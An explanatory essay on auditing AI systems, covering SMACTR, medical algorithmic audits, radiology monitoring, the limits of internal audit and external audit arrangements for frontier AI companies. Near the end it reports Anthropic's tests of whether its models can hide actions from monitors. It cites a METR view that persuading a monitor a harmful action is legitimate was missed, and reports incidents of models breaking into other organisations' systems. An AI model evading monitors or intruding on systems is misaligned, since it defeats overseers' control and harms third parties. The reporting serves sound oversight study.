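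Oakden-Rayner said in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) that these risks "were only detected via audit". That is fair as a comparison with the headline accuracy figures, but it is harder to credit SMACTR. The error analysis that Liu and colleagues had added revealed the problem with abnormal bones, and the study treats the Stanford test as separate from the audit. A careful team with no framework might have found both risks by testing the model at another hospital and studying its ten mistakes, but the study had no such team for comparison.

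### Skin cancer and chest X-rays in Birmingham

*The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) sets out a plan to audit DERM, a Skin Analytics system that sorts patients with suspected skin cancer and was already in use at University Hospitals Birmingham. Clinicians and the developer would go through the five stages together. The researchers would also interview the people involved about whether the audit helped them detect and report safety problems, and how it fitted in with the hospital's existing checks. The hip-fracture study had not looked into these questions.

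GSTT CSC's *Fellow in Clinical AI, Cohort 2*, an undated profile of a trainee doctor who worked on the audit, reports that the team had finished it, presented the findings at a conference and begun finalising a report. The trainee had analysed clinicians' comments on the images and reviewed the risk matrix. The profile doesn't give the findings. The University of Birmingham's profile of the plan's lead author, *Dr Aditya (Adi) Kale BMedSci MBChB*, lists recent publications, some from 2026, but none is a paper on the audit. Until the results are published, outsiders can't judge whether the audit found anything that the hospital's ordinary checks had missed.

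Other studies of DERM can't fill that gap, because they evaluate the product without using SMACTR. However, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* describes a similar way of learning from errors. Three dermatologists and an AI expert reviewed each cancer that DERM had missed and asked whether DERM should have assessed the lesion at all, whether the lesion looked unusual and whether the AI itself was at fault. An audit team could use those questions in its own error analysis.

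Auditors in Birmingham have since used the medical audit on other products. According to GSTT CSC's profile *Sonam Vadera*, a Birmingham radiologist applied it to a system that reports normal chest X-rays without a human reader. The team had compared the system's reports with radiologists' reports on more than 140,000 X-rays and was reviewing the disagreements one by one. The sample is far larger than the hip-fracture audit's, but this profile doesn't give results either. The trainee from the skin-cancer audit had moved on to auditing a system for detecting breast cancer.

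At least one hospital trust has found the method worth repeating. However, Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, who co-wrote the medical framework, work in Birmingham, and another co-author carried out the hip-fracture audit. These cases don't show whether a hospital with no connection to these researchers would choose the method or be able to carry it out. Liu and colleagues left open who should do the audits, since few clinicians have the necessary training in both medicine and computing.

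### How hospitals monitor AI now

Most hospitals seem to do something simpler. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports on interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, held between April and June 2024. Most of the AI projects they discussed had not yet gone fully live. The usual monitoring method was to review past cases by hand and compare the AI's answer with the radiologist's report. If both the radiologist and the AI miss a fracture, the case counts as agreement.

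The radiologists complained most about a lack of resources and uncertainty over how to monitor so many different products. Chow and colleagues chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so the average department may well do less monitoring. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the UK's Royal College of Radiologists recommends that each department keep an inventory of its AI products, make a named person responsible for monitoring, and check how people use the AI, how it fits into their work and how accurate it is. The College distinguishes between evaluation before or at deployment, periodic audits and continuous monitoring.

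Its sample audit concerns an AI that detects collapsed lungs. The hospital first runs the AI without showing clinicians its answers, and counts the cases that the AI caught and the radiologists missed. Once clinicians can see the answers, the hospital repeats the audit at intervals. If disagreement between the AI and the radiologists rose from 3% to 8% between two audits, for example, the department could review the affected cases and monitor the system more closely until staff understood why.

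The College also describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the AI's recall rate, to nearly half of all examinations. The site fixed the problem by setting a new threshold. This resembles what happened to the hip-fracture model at Stanford, except that here the patients and the hospital had stayed the same. An audit before launch could not have caught the problem, because the upgrade came later.

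Much of this advice would fit into a medical algorithmic audit, including the attention to intended use, patterns of error and repeated checks. But the guidance's main reference list includes neither SMACTR nor the work of Liu and colleagues. The College may have reached similar conclusions from ordinary clinical audit, which hospitals have practised for decades.

### Technology companies and official guidance

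It is unclear whether any technology company has carried out a full SMACTR audit of one of its own products. Most of the researchers who proposed SMACTR worked at Google, but this doesn't establish that Google adopted it, and the worked example from Raji and colleagues is invented. A company could also have used SMACTR without publishing the results, since few companies would want to publish a list of their product's faults.

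Citations are a poor guide to whether SMACTR has been used. Chow and colleagues describe the framework and its medical adaptation in their introduction, but the monitoring methods their interviewees reported were manual comparison, user reports, surveys, human correction of measurements and software that extracts diagnoses from written reports. SMACTR clearly influenced Liu and colleagues, who adapted and acknowledge it. Evidence of use would need to include at least a named system, the stages the auditors completed and their findings. The hip-fracture study includes all three, and the skin-cancer audit in Birmingham lacks only the findings. The trainees' profiles describe the work in Birmingham on chest X-rays and breast cancer as still under way, and don't name either system.

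Research on AI auditing in general contains more proposals than applications. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents about audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. About two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Healthcare was the most common field, at about a third. The database search dates from November 2024, so the review leaves out most of the latest work.

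Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, compared SMACTR with 12 other frameworks for auditing or assuring AI, rating governance, operations and audit separately from 0 to 5. At level 1, the evidence consists of static documents. At level 2, the framework defines risks, controls or stages, but people still do most of the checking by hand. At level 4, the system supplies evidence continuously and software checks it against set limits. The group of frameworks that includes SMACTR typically scored 2 for audit because they define stages, roles and required documents. The group scored 1 or 2 for operations because its evidence comes mainly from datasheets, reports and similar documents.

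The comparison also covers the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Lupo and colleagues placed it in a group that scored well on governance but 0 for audit, because it offers guidance on risks without defining how to carry out an audit. A company that follows NIST's framework therefore still needs an audit procedure, which could be SMACTR. But following NIST's framework is not evidence that a company uses SMACTR.

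Lupo and colleagues designed their scale around continuous, automated checking and gave a 4 to their own framework, which they had built for that purpose. The scale measures how far an audit can be automated, not how many faults it finds. Manual work like that of the radiologist who looked through ten X-rays and noticed the abnormal bones scores poorly on this scale.

Their criticism of documents still applies to products that change often. Their main concern is AI agents, which can choose their own tools, start further agents and exist for only seconds. No auditor could interview the engineers and compile a file for each agent. Even the breast-screening AI, a much simpler system, went wrong after a routine upgrade to other software, and a file completed before launch would have described its behaviour before the upgrade.

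## Whether an organisation can audit itself

The academics who built the hip-fracture model also audited it and published its weaknesses. A company about to sell a product has more to lose by looking for faults, and even more by publishing them, so the medical audits are weak evidence of how a company would behave.

### The case for internal audit

Raji and colleagues argue for internal audit because internal auditors have access to data, unfinished models and staff, and can act before launch. With that access, auditors can trace a high error rate to the training data, the labels or the cutoff score, while the team can still collect different data or redesign the product. They can also recommend changes to how the whole company builds software.

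Raji and colleagues add that a fixed procedure makes people more willing to accept an audit's findings. They cite tax surveys indicating that companies are more likely to respect an audit and pay in full when auditors follow an established method. The comparison makes internal audit look stronger than it is, because a tax office can impose penalties and a company's audit team usually can't.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" acknowledges that auditors who share their employer's interests will find it hard to stay objective, and that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management". Its remedy is for auditors to stay mindful of their own biases and the company's, which is little protection against a manager who wants to release the product quickly. The paper also notes that in industries where internal audit works well, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, it is only one part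 of a wider system of required checks.

### The main objections

The company writes the AI principles its auditors judge it by. Raji and colleagues knew that critics found such principles vague, but used them because no more formal or universal standard existed. Employees and outsiders can at least hold a company to a public principle, but only until the company withdraws it. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms. An auditor applying the old principles would have had to object to either kind of project.

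Outside auditors don't necessarily have a better standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of the most advanced AI before the science can support them. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control.

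The company can also keep the report secret. This can be reasonable, because engineers may speak more frankly in private and the files may contain trade secrets or personal data. Raji and colleagues expect the documents to help external auditors later, but the company would have to hand them over.

Publishing an audit seems to change products. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three commercial systems from *Gender Shades* and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The companies may have differed in other ways, and the retest used the original set of photographs, so some of the improvement may not extend to other faces. Even so, no one has offered evidence this strong for the effect of an unpublished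 audit.

A third objection is that the company pays the auditors and can dismiss them. In finance, the head of internal audit usually reports to a committee of the board rather than to the managers being audited. Raji and colleagues don't specify a reporting line, so a company using SMACTR would need to add one. An outside firm that wants its contract renewed has a similar reason to please its client.

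Finally, managers can overrule the findings. Someone has to weigh a product's risks against its benefits and answer for the decision, and auditors who approved launches themselves would later be checking their own judgment. But managers can easily ignore a warning from people who have no power to enforce it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. A hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed months later, and OpenAI now faces a class action over it. The concerns didn't come from a formal audit, but auditors who can't delay a launch could get the same response.

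### How two of the authors left Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the SMACTR paper with seven others, jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Both left Google within 14 months of the paper's presentation and dispute the company's account of their departures.

In late 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google explain who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google refused. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minority staff. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited the email as behaviour unfit for a manager. Gebru says that she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI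 research, said that the paper reached internal reviewers only a day before its deadline and that it overlooked relevant research.

Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said Google fired her for raising concerns about race and gender inequality and for speaking up about Gebru.

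The two disputes show that an employer can control both the publication of critical work and the jobs of the people who produce it, even when they are well known. A less prominent auditor would have even less protection. Written guarantees would help, such as a rule that only the board can dismiss the head of audit. The disputes can't show that internal audits fail, because neither was about a SMACTR audit and there is no public evidence that Google suppressed an audit finding.

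### Raji's later work, and a case against relying on audits

Raji's later research concentrated on outside auditors. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. They also interviewed 10 leading figures in the field and surveyed 152 people. Auditors shared no clear definitions or standards, so it was hard to verify a company's claim that its system had passed an audit, whoever had carried it out.

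"Who Audits the Auditors?", a field scan of algorithmic auditing, recommended compulsory independent audits against defined standards, with the key findings published. It also recommended that companies tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, involve the groups most at risk in audits, and report incidents of harm in a standard way. It recommended evaluating the auditors too, possibly through accreditation. The scan is a good guide to what auditors do and want, but it doesn't measure whether audits reduce harm, and many auditors would gain work if the law required audits.

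*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable, and that much depends on how the surrounding institutions work. This differs from the SMACTR paper mainly in emphasis, since that paper had already presented internal audit as a complement to outside scrutiny.

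The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, goes further in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023). It argues that audits tend to treat harm as a technical flaw to repair, leave the power of large companies untouched and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as banning some uses. This objection applies to both internal and external audits. But regulators need evidence before they can write or enforce rules, and audits can provide some of it. The argument is strongest where a government accepts audits in place of rules.

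### What outsiders can see

Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that external auditors could access only a model's outputs. This still largely describes usual practice. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code. But the limit comes from law and company policy, which can change. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some non-public data from the largest online platforms, although it doesn't specifically mention code.

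X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code that recommends posts to its users. Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and worked backwards, tracing each decision to whatever produced it. They set aside code that the live system no longer uses, then graded the remaining parts by how much an outsider could inspect:

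- both the logic and its settings are public;
- the logic is public, but X sets the values elsewhere;
- only the request to a hidden service or model is public;
- only a name is public.

They found 13 places where the live code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. One visible rule lowers the ranking of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Its default factor is 0.75, but X may use another value in practice. The parts that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest fell into the two least visible grades. X's growing use of its language model, Grok, made the problem worse, because the release contains neither Grok's prompts nor its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

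Staff at X could have answered some of these questions quickly. Bekavac and Mayer had to check whether code was still in use to avoid mistaking 36 references to settings in abandoned code for further dead ends. An engineer could have told them which code was abandoned. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. The 2020 claim is too strong, but published code is a poor substitute for the interviews and records that SMACTR auditors collect.

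### Letting outside auditors in

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving outside auditors confidential access to the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The auditors could examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They would assess the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues call these third-party audits, although the auditors would work under agreements with the companies, which the stricter definition of the term rules out.

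The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the best practice in early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI. AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of its risks. At AAL-3 auditors would rely even less on the company's word, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a company could still deceive outside auditors about something important, even in a well-run audit.

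To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

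METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI, has since shown what such access can add. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an internal report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low as of 15 July 2026. The METR reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, a reason that will stop applying as the models improve. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would reliably detect a high risk.

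*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, gives more of the reasoning. Anthropic had tested how well its models could hide their actions, and used the results to judge whether they could evade its monitoring. The METR reviewers thought the test missed important tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Confidential examples of past behaviour also led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public version of the report suggested.

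This review was light and relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part, but it made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR, instead of Anthropic, for much of this.

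Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access as the company's own risk team, 春夏冬 reports, except to categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can demand cuts within agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may still state publicly what access it received.

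A month before those terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The new publication rights only weaken the last point, because Anthropic chose to grant the access. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, though. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Social ties may still soften a review in ways outsiders can't see.

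### The White House commitments

Six companies have now promised to have both internal and external auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check them, and an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work. An independent board committee should receive reports from both and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

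The companies and officials agreed dates on 3 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

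The board committee is a good answer to the objection that auditors depend on the managers they judge. The timetable is less reassuring, because the companies may hire their auditors a month before they settle the standards to audit against. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. News coverage of the terms mentions no minimum level of access, no duty to publish and no rule about who pays. A company could apparently meet its pledge with an audit at or below the lowest assurance level.

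AI Now's worry about displacement applies here. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes, and reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord still leaves room for later laws, and legislators could learn from the audits what those laws need to cover.

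### What each kind of audit can establish

An internal audit can establish how a product was developed, including what the engineers knew, which alternatives they rejected and whether anyone acted on a warning, all before the product is released. An external audit can establish whether people who don't work for the company reach the same conclusion from the evidence. External auditors can also examine several competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which none of the four companies could have done for its rivals.

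An outsider can help an internal audit just by asking for files. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR could hardly have run a search that large from outside, but Anthropic might not have noticed the missing transcripts without preparing the files for METR.
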